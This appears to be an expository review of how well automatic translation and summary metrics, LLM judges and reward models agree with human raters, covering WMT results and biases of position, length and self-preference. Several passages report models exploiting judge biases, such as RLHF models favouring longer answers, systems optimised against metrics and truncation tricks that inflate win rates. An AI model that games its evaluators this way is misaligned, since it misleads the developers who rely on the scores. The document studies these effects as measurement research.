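StalePO ranks last on both reference-based metrics but first according to the judge. The reversal is only partial, because the judge's second-best method also has the second-highest BLEU. Still, a team relying on COMET would have rejected the model that improved most by the company's own standards. Following those standards can lower the score. For example, the style guide calls for everyday Hindi versions of English words such as "enter", while the old edits use more formal vocabulary.

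### What people confirmed

All three teams also had people judge the translations.

| Trained model | Judges | Result compared with the starting model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WALAR, Azerbaijani–Portuguese | Native speakers | Better 42%, equal 34%, worse 24% |
| WALAR, English–Kannada | Native speakers | Better 51%, equal 39%, worse 10% |
| M²PO, English to Chinese, German and Japanese | Experts, blind | Fully faithful translations rose from 72.7% to 89.1% |
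| StalePO, English–Hindi | Professional translators | Translations passing all seven checks rose by 13.8 points |

This is good evidence that optimising against automatic scores can produce translations that people find better, but weaker evidence for the particular remedies, because none of these evaluations included a model trained by a simpler method. People did not compare WALAR with a version that had only the language check, or M²PO with ordinary CPO. Nor did they compare StalePO with DPO, so the order of the methods in the previous table depends on the LLM judge. StalePO's 4.6-point gain on English–Turkish had no human check.

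M²PO's human evaluation included GPT-4o-mini, which had supplied half of the training candidates. GPT-4o-mini's translations were fully faithful 87.1% of the time, two percentage points below M²PO's. The difference is nine translations out of 450, too few to show that the trained model was more faithful. The sample deliberately included difficult cases, so these percentages don't describe ordinary text.

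The StalePO results are harder to interpret as a measure of usefulness. Dhaipule and colleagues could not publish the actual pass rates, so the gain might be from 20% to 34% or from 50% to 64%. Human judges recorded large gains in fluency (37.3 points) and style (15.9 points), but the pass rate for accuracy fell by 3.5 points. Most of the additional accuracy errors were minor, usually words left untranslated.

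The combined score gives every failed check the same weight. If 20 of 100 notices gained the right style and five others acquired a mistranslation, the full-pass rate could rise by 15 percentage points. The company might be satisfied, but residents who received the mistranslated notices would have been better off with the old model.

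## Agreement of automatic metrics with annotators in translation and summarisation

In Amazon's English–Hindi experiment, the trained model had a lower COMET score than the starting model, but professional translators passed more of its translations. To learn how often a metric gets such comparisons right, researchers do a meta-evaluation, in which they collect human scores for many outputs and check whether the metric ranks them in the same order.

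### How to test a metric

A metric can be tested at two levels. System-level tests check whether it agrees with people about which system is better overall, while segment-level tests check whether it agrees with them about individual translations of the same sentence or paragraph.

The simplest system-level measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric orders as people do. Its weakness is that it treats a near-tie like a clear win. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) allows for uncertainty. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, write it as

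SPA = 1 − average of |p(human) − p(metric)|

Each p comes from a statistical test on one pair of systems. It is near 0 if the first system scores clearly higher and near 1 if it scores clearly lower. Suppose p is 0.45 for the human scores and 0.55 for the metric. The metric has the order wrong, so the pair counts as 0 in pairwise accuracy, but it counts as 0.90 in SPA because neither set of scores clearly separates the systems. If p is 0.02 for the human scores and 0.98 for the metric, the pair counts as 0.04 in SPA.

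Segment accuracy measures how often a metric agrees with annotators on whether the first translation is better, the second is better, or they are tied. Annotators often give two translations the same score, but a metric that outputs scores such as 81.3 and 81.1 almost never does. Tie calibration therefore treats score differences below a threshold as ties, using the threshold that maximises the metric's accuracy.

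In this invented example, four systems translate two texts. Each cell gives the human score and then the metric's score.

| System | Text 1 | Text 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 / 70 | 70 / 90 | 80 / 80 |
| B | 60 / 90 | 90 / 60 | 75 / 75 |
| C | 70 / 50 | 50 / 70 | 60 / 60 |
| D | 40 / 60 | 60 / 40 | 50 / 50 |

The metric's scores are the human scores with the two texts swapped. The averages and p-values therefore match exactly, and SPA is a perfect 1. But the metric orders only six of the 12 pairs of single translations correctly, so segment accuracy is 0.5.

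This matters if a company uses the metric to pick the best translation of each text. It would publish B's version of Text 1 and A's version of Text 2, which people rated 60 and 70, an average of 65. If it had used system A for both texts, the average would have been 80.

### The split result at WMT25

The WMT25 evaluation task covered 48 metrics and 16 language pairs, with around 20 translation systems per pair. Lavie and colleagues found that raters based on large language models were best at ranking systems, while three older methods were best at ranking individual translations. These older methods all compare the translation with a reference. chrF measures simple overlap, and the other two use a language model to match words with similar meanings. The table gives averages for the 14 language pairs that had references.

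| Metric | Type | SPA | Segment accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA V2 | LLM judge | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity to reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Overlap with reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Similarity to reference | 0.770 | 0.553 |
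| COMET-22 | Trained metric with reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi-22 | Trained metric, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |

The segment figures look low partly because of ties. The organisers included a "sentinel" metric that uses only the source text, so it gives every translation the same score and always predicts a tie. Its accuracy was 0.193, so annotators presumably gave equal scores to about 19% of pairs. A metric that ranked translations at random and never predicted a tie would get half of the untied pairs right, or about 40% of all pairs.

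YiSi-1's 56% is only modestly better than guessing. Claude 4's 35% is below it, which would be strange for a judge that ranks systems so well unless it often gave the same score to translations that annotators scored differently. Tie calibration, which can merge close scores, can't separate equal ones.

Another sentinel metric takes only the translation as input, so it can reward good writing but cannot check the meaning. Its segment accuracy was still 0.494, slightly above GPT-4.1's.

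Lavie and colleagues call the strength of the older metrics surprising and do not claim to have explained it. They point out that the texts were fewer, longer and harder than in previous years, and that the languages were more varied. Changing from SPA to ordinary pairwise accuracy made almost no difference. The choice of texts may also have helped chrF, because the organisers used it to find the half of the texts on which the systems' translations differed most, and people rated only that half.

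Another reason COMET-22 trailed chrF is that some translation systems had been optimised for trained metrics. The organisers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic scores might favour systems that use such metrics to choose their outputs. Without the systems optimised for metrics, COMET-22's SPA rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's hardly changed (0.789 to 0.786), so this optimisation accounts for much of the gap but not all of it.

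References still helped TASER, which prompts OpenAI's o3 model to reason about each translation. Its segment accuracy was 0.549 with a reference and 0.499 without one.

### Tests designed to fool a metric

Average agreement with annotators can hide a metric's consistent weakness, so researchers also build challenge sets, collections of examples that each target one kind of mistake. At WMT25, challenge sets showed that metrics could give good scores to fluent text unrelated to the source. If a water notice were translated as a well-written paragraph about swimming pool hours, a metric with this weakness might still score it well.

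The challenge sets also revealed systematic gender bias, unstable scores for very poor translations, and weak agreement with annotators in languages with little written data. A gender-biased metric might score a translation with a male doctor higher than one with a female doctor when the source doesn't specify the doctor's sex. Because the bias is always in the same direction, averaging over more texts would not remove it.

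Automatic metrics did much worse than people when they had to mark the wrong words and rate how serious each error was, and their results varied greatly between languages.

### What one annotator's score can show

The main WMT25 results compare each metric with a single set of human scores. If two annotators' scores correlate at r and their errors are independent, a metric that measured true quality perfectly would correlate with either annotator at only √r. For English–Chinese, where r was 0.23, the perfect metric would correlate at 0.48, which would look mediocre even though it is about twice the correlation between the two annotators.

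In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters ranked translation systems in closer agreement with people than trained metrics did, and that the models' correlations with human annotators exceeded those between annotators. This is useful for organisations that can't send private documents to an outside company. But it doesn't show that the models judge translations better than people do, since a model can agree with one annotator more closely than a second annotator does simply because its scores contain less random error.

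### LLM judges pull ahead at WMT26

A year later, LLM judges led at both levels. The organisers had changed the human evaluation so that annotators, still using a form of ESA, saw three translations at once (WMT, 2026).

The segment-level measure, Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), was also new. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) introduced it. For each pair of translations of the same text, PDP takes the difference between their human scores and the difference between their metric scores, then correlates the two sets of differences. Getting a large difference right therefore raises a metric's PDP more than getting a small one right. In the four-system example above, PDP would be about 0.05 if each pair counts in both directions.

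*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its translation models, reproduces results from the WMT26 findings for eight translation directions.

| Metric | Uses a reference | PDP | SPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.540 | 0.822 |
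| BERTScore | Yes | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| CometKiwi-22 | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

Newer models are probably one reason for the change, but not the only one. PDP penalises a judge less for giving round scores, because it counts equal scores as a difference of zero rather than as a wrong answer. The references were also different. WMT had announced that they would be machine translations corrected by people or selected by a program, which may have weakened the metrics that rely on them. Nearly every metric, including chrF, scored higher on SPA than in 2025, so the two years' figures can't be compared directly.

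Still, the two LLM judges led by a large margin at segment level, and they did so without references. chrF beat xCOMET-XXL on both measures, so a trained metric is not always a safer choice than an overlap metric.

Automatic metrics, like human annotators, may judge translations better when they compare two side by side. *PEAR* (2026) introduces metrics that take the source and two translations and predict which translation is better and by how much. Training also encourages the prediction to change sign when the translations are swapped. On WMT24 data, these metrics agreed with human judgements better than metrics that scored one translation at a time, even with the same training data and underlying models.

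### Tencent's rubric against ten annotators

Tencent's team developed an LLM judge, TransRubric, which checks a translation against a list of criteria and marks the type and severity of each error before giving a score. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the underlying model, it reached a PDP of 0.744 and an SPA of 0.920 on the WMT26 data. Gemini's own entry scored 0.736 and 0.924, so the rubric added very little.

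The team also compared TransRubric with ten professional annotators on 217 texts in Chinese or English, each with three translations, which gives 651 pairs. Translation experts revised the annotators' scores and averaged them to produce the gold standard.

TransRubric chose the same translation as the gold standard in 59.9% of pairs, compared with 54.7% for the average annotator. Three annotators did slightly better than TransRubric, and the best reached 61.3%. TransRubric's developers reported this result themselves, though they note that the comparison may favour the annotators because their scores went into the gold standard. The result suggests that TransRubric is at least as good as a typical annotator at choosing the better translation. But guessing would be right about half the time, so neither is reliable on a single pair.

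*Hy-MT3* also claims that TransRubric is far more consistent than people. Its scores for the same translation had a standard deviation of 3.3 points over ten runs, compared with 15.6 points across the ten annotators. The first figure measures how much one program's scores vary between runs, while the second measures how much different people disagree. A closer comparison would be with one annotator scoring the same translation ten times. A program with a strong fixed bias could also have a standard deviation of zero.

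TransRubric's main results average the scores of two judges, a Qwen model and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was also one of the translation systems under test. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranked first with an average of 94.1, but it ranked fourth under GEMBA scoring with a different judge. One possible explanation is self-preference, the tendency of a model to score its own output higher.

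### Which systems and languages are in the test

The systems in a test can change which metric appears best. Shayegh and Kazemi separate errors of adequacy, which affect meaning, from errors of fluency, which make the text ungrammatical or unnatural. They describe the balance between the two with

β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency)

where each variance measures how much the systems differ from one another. If the systems' adequacy scores have a standard deviation of 4 and their fluency scores one of 2, β is 16/20, or 0.8. Human rankings will then depend mostly on adequacy, and a metric that ignores clumsy wording can still do well. The same metric could look poor in a test of systems that all convey the meaning but differ in style.

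Recent WMT data have tended to favour metrics sensitive to adequacy. Shayegh and Kazemi propose giving some systems more weight than others, so that evaluators can set β deliberately. A court would presumably want a high β, which favours adequacy over fluency, because a wrong sentence does more damage there than a clumsy one.

*XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on translations with controlled amounts of error and found that translations of equal quality received different scores in different languages. These differences can distort averages across languages. Suppose a metric scores good translations at about 90 in German and 75 in Korean. A ten-point drop may then represent quite different declines in quality in the two languages, but a plain average treats them as equal. Putting the scores on a common scale before averaging makes the comparison fairer.

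### References that contain mistakes

Using a reference-based metric means assuming that the reference is a good translation. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) checked this assumption in *REBEAL*, using the WMT campaigns in which annotators marked errors in both the human references and the system outputs. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, no human reference came first in any of the three pairs. The reference ranked second of 15 for Japanese–Chinese and eighth of 15 for English–Spanish, and the two English–German references ranked sixth and ninth of 19.

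Between 19% and 87% of reference segments had at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. However, the 2022 English–Chinese reference ranked first among the available translations even though 86% of its segments had errors.

The researchers then damaged references in seven ways and compared the scores that metrics gave the same translation against the clean and damaged references. The table shows how often four kinds of damage raised the score, averaged over German, Chinese and Korean.

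| Damage to the reference | chrF | BERTScore | xCOMET | MetricX-24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typos | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Replaced by another language | 0% | 0% | 12% | 14% |
| "Not" added or removed | 6% | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| Names swapped | 98% | 95% | 27% | 23% |

As in the reinforcement learning experiments, MetricX-24 distinguished poorly between languages. Replacing the reference with an unrelated sentence in the right language worsened the translation's score by 7.1 points on average on MetricX's 25-point scale, but replacing it with a translation into the wrong language worsened the score by only 0.8.

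The result for swapped names is puzzling. chrF rose by an average of 43 points, but changing a few names in a reference can't raise character overlap that much for an ordinary translation. The translations in this test may have contained the same wrong names, or the swap may have changed more of the sentence than intended. If the translation and the reference both name the wrong painter, chrF can't detect the error because it doesn't use the source. xCOMET and MetricX-24 do use the source, so their failures in about a quarter of cases are more worrying.

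Both of these metrics gave higher scores on average with the clean reference, so Kim and colleagues' conclusion that no metric detects swapped names is too strong. In the worst case, swapped names changed the order of eight of the 36 pairs among nine translation systems. Ordinary references probably cause less trouble, because names accounted for 3% to 15% of the reference errors in the three datasets that recorded them.

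### Summaries of long documents

Stiennon and colleagues found several years ago that ROUGE, an overlap metric, agreed poorly with annotators' judgements of summaries. People later preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of older fine-tuned models, although the older models scored much higher on ROUGE.

In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison beyond news. They tested 14 metrics, as well as LLM judges, on seven datasets with more than 1,500 human-rated summaries. The longer documents were scientific, government and legal texts of 2,000 to 27,000 words. ROUGE and BLEU correlated weakly or even negatively with the human ratings. LLM judges and neural metrics built for summarisation did considerably better, especially on writing quality.

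ROUGE may have been at a disadvantage here because it was designed to use a reference, and the study focused on evaluation without references. The finding that automatic raters do best on writing quality is only partly reassuring, because Summary B of the water notice would also score well on that measure.

The researchers also used an LLM judge's comments to improve summaries. The judge scored each summary from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and briefly explained each score. A model then revised the summary wherever a score was too low, and the process repeated until the scores were high enough or it reached a limit. Human evaluators preferred the revised summary in 89% of cases. For low-quality summaries, accuracy improved by up to 33% and coverage by up to 39%. An LLM judge can therefore give useful advice on a poor summary, which is an easier task than choosing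 between two good ones.

### Summaries for a particular reader

Most of these tests assume that a summary is equally good for every reader. Cachola, Kriz and colleagues instead asked whether a summary gave a particular reader what they needed (*Information Satisfaction*, 2026). Summary A of the water notice is clearly better for a resident, but a plumber who only wants to know when the main will be working again might reasonably prefer Summary B.

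Twenty volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students, typed in questions from their own work. For each question, the system found ten relevant paper abstracts, and two models each summarised them twice, once with a description of the reader and once without. The volunteers compared the four summaries in pairs and could reject both summaries in a pair. They didn't know which model or instructions had produced each summary.

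Both traditional metrics and LLM judges agreed poorly with these choices. The researchers deliberately didn't measure agreement between volunteers, because people with different needs should choose differently, so it's hard to say how well a good metric could have done. But the volunteers knew what they wanted to find out, so their choices are closer to a test of usefulness than most annotators' ratings.

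The researchers also changed existing summaries in controlled ways. When they added irrelevant sentences, ROUGE scores fell at every step, as they should. The LLM judges were inconsistent. Llama 3.3 70B's scores fell clearly for coherence but not for relevance.

In another test, the researchers rebuilt a summary one sentence at a time. ROUGE tended to fall as the summary became more complete, even though overlap with a complete reference should have grown. They suspect an effect of length. Llama's scores tended to rise, but they rose at no more than 13% of the steps, so a summary could gain an important sentence without any change in its score.

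Nearly all the metrics' scores also changed when a model lengthened or shortened the summary with edits meant to preserve its content. Part of this test is too strict because it used a rank correlation, which counts a tiny but consistent change as a complete failure. The judges, Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Prometheus 7B, are also well behind current models. These tests show what to check in a new judge, but they are weak evidence about how the best judges would perform.

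### Do LLM judges undervalue human summaries?

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, asked nine small models, mostly with 1 to 12 billion parameters, to choose between a human summary and one by a language model. They used 562 news and how-to articles whose human summaries were about 100 words long, and asked for model summaries of the same length. Each of the nine judged every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times.

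The judges rarely chose the human summary. For all but the smallest judge, the preference for the model's summary grew as its wording differed more from the human summary's. When the two were similar, the choice often depended on their order. Larger judges tended to pick the second summary and smaller ones the first.

Fang and colleagues describe this as a bias towards text by other language models, but no person judged which summaries were better. The model judges may sometimes have been right, since people preferred model summaries to human-written ones in several of the earlier experiments. The best evidence for a bias is that judges with 7 and 12 billion parameters also favoured the summaries of a model with only 1 billion. A human comparison of the same pairs would still be needed to show how much of the preference was a mistake.

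The order effect is easier to interpret, because a summary's quality doesn't depend on whether it is shown first or second. Running every comparison in both orders exposes the effect, though it can leave many pairs without a winner.

### Combining a metric with human ratings

Automatic metrics are most reliable for comparing whole systems over many texts, in languages where the metric has been tested and when none of the systems has been optimised for it. They are much less reliable for choosing between two good outputs or deciding whether one output is safe to use. People still have to make those judgements, which is expensive.

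Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, therefore propose using a metric to reduce the number of human ratings instead of replacing them. People rate some of the texts, and the metric scores all of them. The estimated lead of one system over another is

λ · (metric's lead on unrated texts) + (human lead − λ · metric's lead) on rated texts

where λ sets how much weight the metric gets. Suppose people rate 200 texts and put system A ahead by 3 points. The metric puts A ahead by 6 points on the same texts and by 5 on another 2,000. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 2.5 + (3 − 3), or 2.5. The metric exaggerates A's lead, but it does so on both sets of texts, so the exaggeration largely cancels. What remains is a small correction because the 200 rated texts seem to have suited A slightly better than the rest.

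With the best choice of λ and many unrated texts, the share of human ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between human and metric score differences on individual texts. A correlation of 0.6 saves about 36% of the ratings, and one of 0.3 saves only 9%. A metric's agreement with people on single outputs therefore matters even for comparing whole systems.

The method needs the rated texts to be a representative sample. If people rate only the hardest texts, the correction may be wrong for the others. The method estimates how the annotators would have rated all the texts, including any mistakes they would have made.

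## Agreement of model judges with people in dialogue

A judge can check a translation or a summary against its source, but when a resident asks an assistant how to store boiled tap water, there is no source and many different answers would be good. Developers therefore usually ask another language model which of two answers is better, or use a reward model's score.

### From a prompt to a win rate

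*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic procedure. The judge's prompt contains the user's question, two answers labelled Assistant A and Assistant B, and an instruction to pick the better one or declare a tie. The judge then compares the same pair in the opposite order. An answer wins only if the judge picks it both times, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie.

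The win rate is the share of questions on which a model's answer wins. A model that wins on 50 questions, ties on 20 and loses on 30 has a win rate of 60% if a tie counts as half a win, and 62.5% if the evaluator leaves ties out. The choice of opponent affects the win rate much more. In Arena-Hard, which *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes, a GPT-4 judge compares each model's answers to 500 difficult prompts with those of another version of GPT-4, so a win rate of 40% could be very good.

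### The origin of "as good as a human"

The claim that model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models and about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. They also tested judges on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. The table shows how often two judges gave the same verdict on the opening questions from MT-Bench.

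| Who is compared | Ties included | Ties left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, MT-Bench | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a voter, Chatbot Arena | 64% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 and a voter, Chatbot Arena | 54% | 83% |
| Claude and a voter, Chatbot Arena | 53% | 84% |
| Guessing | 33% | 50% |

The figures usually quoted from MT-Bench are 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people and 81% between two people, both with ties left out. Leaving out ties removes 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. The totals imply that when at least one side called a tie, GPT-4 and people agreed only about a third of the time. Two people agreed slightly less often in such cases, so the claim that GPT-4 agrees with people as well as they agree with each other holds up, but the 85% figure describes close calls poorly.

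Leaving out ties also makes weak judges look better. GPT-3.5 and Claude agree with people almost as often as GPT-4 does when ties are left out, but their agreement is about ten points lower than GPT-4's when ties count. This is partly because their verdicts changed more often when the answers swapped places, and each change was counted as a tie.

When a person disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its reasoning. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The reasoning may have pointed out something they had missed, but Wen and colleagues' experiments give some reason to worry that a model's explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong.

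### Position

To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice and showed the two answers to judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first in 30% of cases and whichever came second in 5%.

Claude-v1 favoured the first answer 75% of the time, but only 11% of the time after the researchers renamed the assistants, which suggests a bias towards the name "Assistant A".

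These figures overstate the problem for ordinary comparisons, because two answers from the same model are often about equally good. Showing GPT-4 three examples of good judgements raised its consistency to 77.5%, though greater consistency does not guarantee accuracy.

### Length and the AlpacaEval correction

Zheng and colleagues tested whether model judges favour longer answers, using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded copy in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

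Length still influenced GPT-4's judgements, despite its good result here. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a version of GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be detailed.

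They proposed a correction that asks what the win rate would have been if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's. A logistic regression first predicts the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = σ( model term + φ · tanh(length difference / s) + instruction term )

The model term measures how good the model is relative to the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The effect of length on the judge is φ, and the standard deviation of the length differences is s. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra word matters less than the one before. Setting the length difference to zero gives the length-controlled win rate.

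Suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 1, the answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the instruction term is zero. The regression predicts a win rate of σ(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. Without the length term, the predicted rate is σ(−0.4), or 40%, so only the length of its answers had put the model above 50%.

| Model | Win rate when concise / normal / detailed | Length-controlled win rate |
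| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 |

The correction works well for Mixtral and much less well for Claude 2.1. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also reports that one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the requested length.

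Across 38 models, the length correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement could be chance (p = 0.07). The models that lost the most places in the ranking were open models that had been through RLHF. Dubois and colleagues think this is consistent with such models having exploited the judge's bias towards longer answers.

Correcting win rates for answer length can create a new way to inflate them. The researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that did well and were about as long as the baseline's. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to brevity. Penalising large values of φ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

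The regression is also flawed in principle because it treats every effect of length as bias. If the longer answer about boiled water adds that the resident should keep it in a clean, covered container, the judge may have been right to prefer it.

### Formatting

Dubois and colleagues mention lists as another feature that can sway a judge, and suggest adding such features to the regression. The effect of formatting is hard to isolate because turning a paragraph into a list usually changes its length and wording too. Zheng and colleagues' padding test doesn't isolate it either, since both versions of each answer contained a list.

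The clearest sign of a formatting bias comes from Eisenstein and colleagues' training experiments, in which optimised dialogue answers contained lists far more often than the human comparisons could justify. Reward-model developers now test for this kind of problem. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes RM-Bench, a benchmark that measures whether reward models can detect small changes in content without being influenced by differences in style.

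### Self-preference

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a win rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so the researchers drew no conclusion about whether model judges are biased towards their own answers.

Dubois and colleagues faced the same difficulty. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, compared with 32.7% from GPT-4 Turbo, but it also gave Claude 3 Opus a higher win rate than GPT-4 Turbo did. As judges, all three models ranked the same five systems in the same order.

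A judge might also prefer its own answers because they are better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, dealt with this by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer avoids commas or whether code passes a test. Twelve models judged one another's outputs and their own, one criterion at a time. The measure of self-preference is

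(share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A judge that passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the excess was statistically significant for only two. On code, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5, while Qwen 3 235B had a ratio below 1. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, at 97%. An accurate judge can have a large ratio because it passes so few of other models' failures. For example, a judge that passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures has a ratio of 20.

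GPT-5's failures might also be subtler than those of weaker models. When Pombal and colleagues compared only code that was about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups.

This could happen without favouritism, because a model that misunderstood a task when writing the code may misunderstand it in the same way when judging. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), who built the Last Translation Benchmark, make a similar point about translation, where a model judge may miss an error for the same reason the translator made it. The developer gets an inflated score either way, but hiding who wrote the answer would only help against favouritism.

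The study also covers HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with 48,562 criteria. No program can check most of these, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five model judges as the reference. GPT-5 favoured itself over other models by about 4.6 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B favoured itself by nearly 11. The two Llama judges showed no such bias. Self-preference was stronger for criteria about emergency referrals than for those about accuracy, which is worrying if developers use a model to check whether their own assistant sends people to hospital when it should.

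Self-preference was much worse when judges chose between two answers than when they checked criteria, at least among the open models tested in both settings. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking when developers train on such verdicts, but they did not test this.

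### Right on average, wrong on close calls

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) compared model judges with 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes on answers from 20 models. GPT-4o matched 67.7% of the individual votes that weren't ties, but its ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of 0.96 with the voters' ranking. A panel of several judges did little better than GPT-4o on individual votes, matching 68.6%.

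The two results are compatible because random errors cancel. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 60% of questions, and the judge matches each vote with a probability of 0.67. The judge will then pick A on about

0.60 × 0.67 + 0.40 × 0.33 = 53%

of questions. Over 805 questions, the number in AlpacaEval, it would put A ahead about 97% of the time. But suppose B writes longer answers and this shifts the judge's choices by five points in B's favour. A's share falls to 48%, and the judge now puts A ahead only about 18% of the time. Adding more questions would make the wrong result more certain.

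A judge's overall agreement with people also depends on the mix of easy and hard pairs. A judge that agrees with people on 92% of 800 easy pairs and 55% of 200 close ones has an overall agreement of about 85%, the same as GPT-4's on MT-Bench. A developer comparing this week's model with last week's will mostly have close pairs, so the relevant figure is nearer 55%. In Zheng and colleagues' data, agreement between GPT-4 and people ranged from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. One of their six models, LLaMA-13B, had no dialogue training, which must have made many of the comparisons easy.

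Some pairs are hard to judge because the judge has to know the right answer. In 14 of 20 trials on maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer, sometimes to a problem it could solve when asked separately. Telling it to solve the problem before judging reduced this to six. Having it solve the problem separately, then giving it that solution as a reference, reduced it to three. On *JudgeBench* (2024), which focuses on difficult questions with objectively correct answers, a GPT-4o judge scored only 57%.

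Later models do better, but their accuracy varies by task. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues tested judges by asking them to find the one good answer among four (*RewardBench 2*, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5% across six kinds of task, but scored 61.9% at picking the answer that followed a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u".

### Does a better reward model train a better assistant?

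Reward models have their own benchmarks. The original *RewardBench* (2024) consists of prompts with one chosen and one rejected answer, and the score is how often the reward model rates the chosen one higher. Developers use such scores to pick a reward model for training, which makes sense only if a higher score leads to a better assistant.

Frick and colleagues had nine reward models each score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. They used the scores to make nine sets of preference pairs and trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set with DPO. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

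The best of the nine models scored 1,216 and the starting model scored 1,178, which corresponds to a win rate of about 55% for the best model. Four of the nine scored slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. This suggests that the leaderboard didn't help in choosing among the top reward models. It doesn't show that a high score is harmful, because all nine reward models already did well on RewardBench.

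The best predictor was how often a reward model matched individual votes. How well it ranked whole models had almost no predictive value. This makes sense because training uses the reward model to choose between answers from a single model, which differ only slightly. Scores on a reward model's weakest categories were also more predictive than its average score, perhaps because training exploits any weakness in the reward model. But with only nine reward models and dozens of possible measures, some of the correlations will be high by chance.

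Frick and colleagues also adjusted the votes for style, which made agreement with human votes a slightly worse predictor but left accuracy on questions with checkable answers as good a predictor as before. Part of what a reward model learns from votes is therefore probably a preference for certain styles.

Malik and colleagues got a more encouraging result for best-of-n sampling. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and performance when choosing the best of 16 answers was 0.87. The score predicted results less well in reinforcement learning. When they trained the same starting model with 17 reward models, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good results. Some of the top scorers produced much worse results because they came from a different line of models than the one being trained.

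They advise copying the recipe of a good reward model and applying it to one's own model, instead of downloading the top-scoring one. They consider a good score necessary for RLHF but not sufficient. They measured outcomes with automatic tests of skills such as maths and coding, so the study doesn't show which of the trained models people would have preferred.

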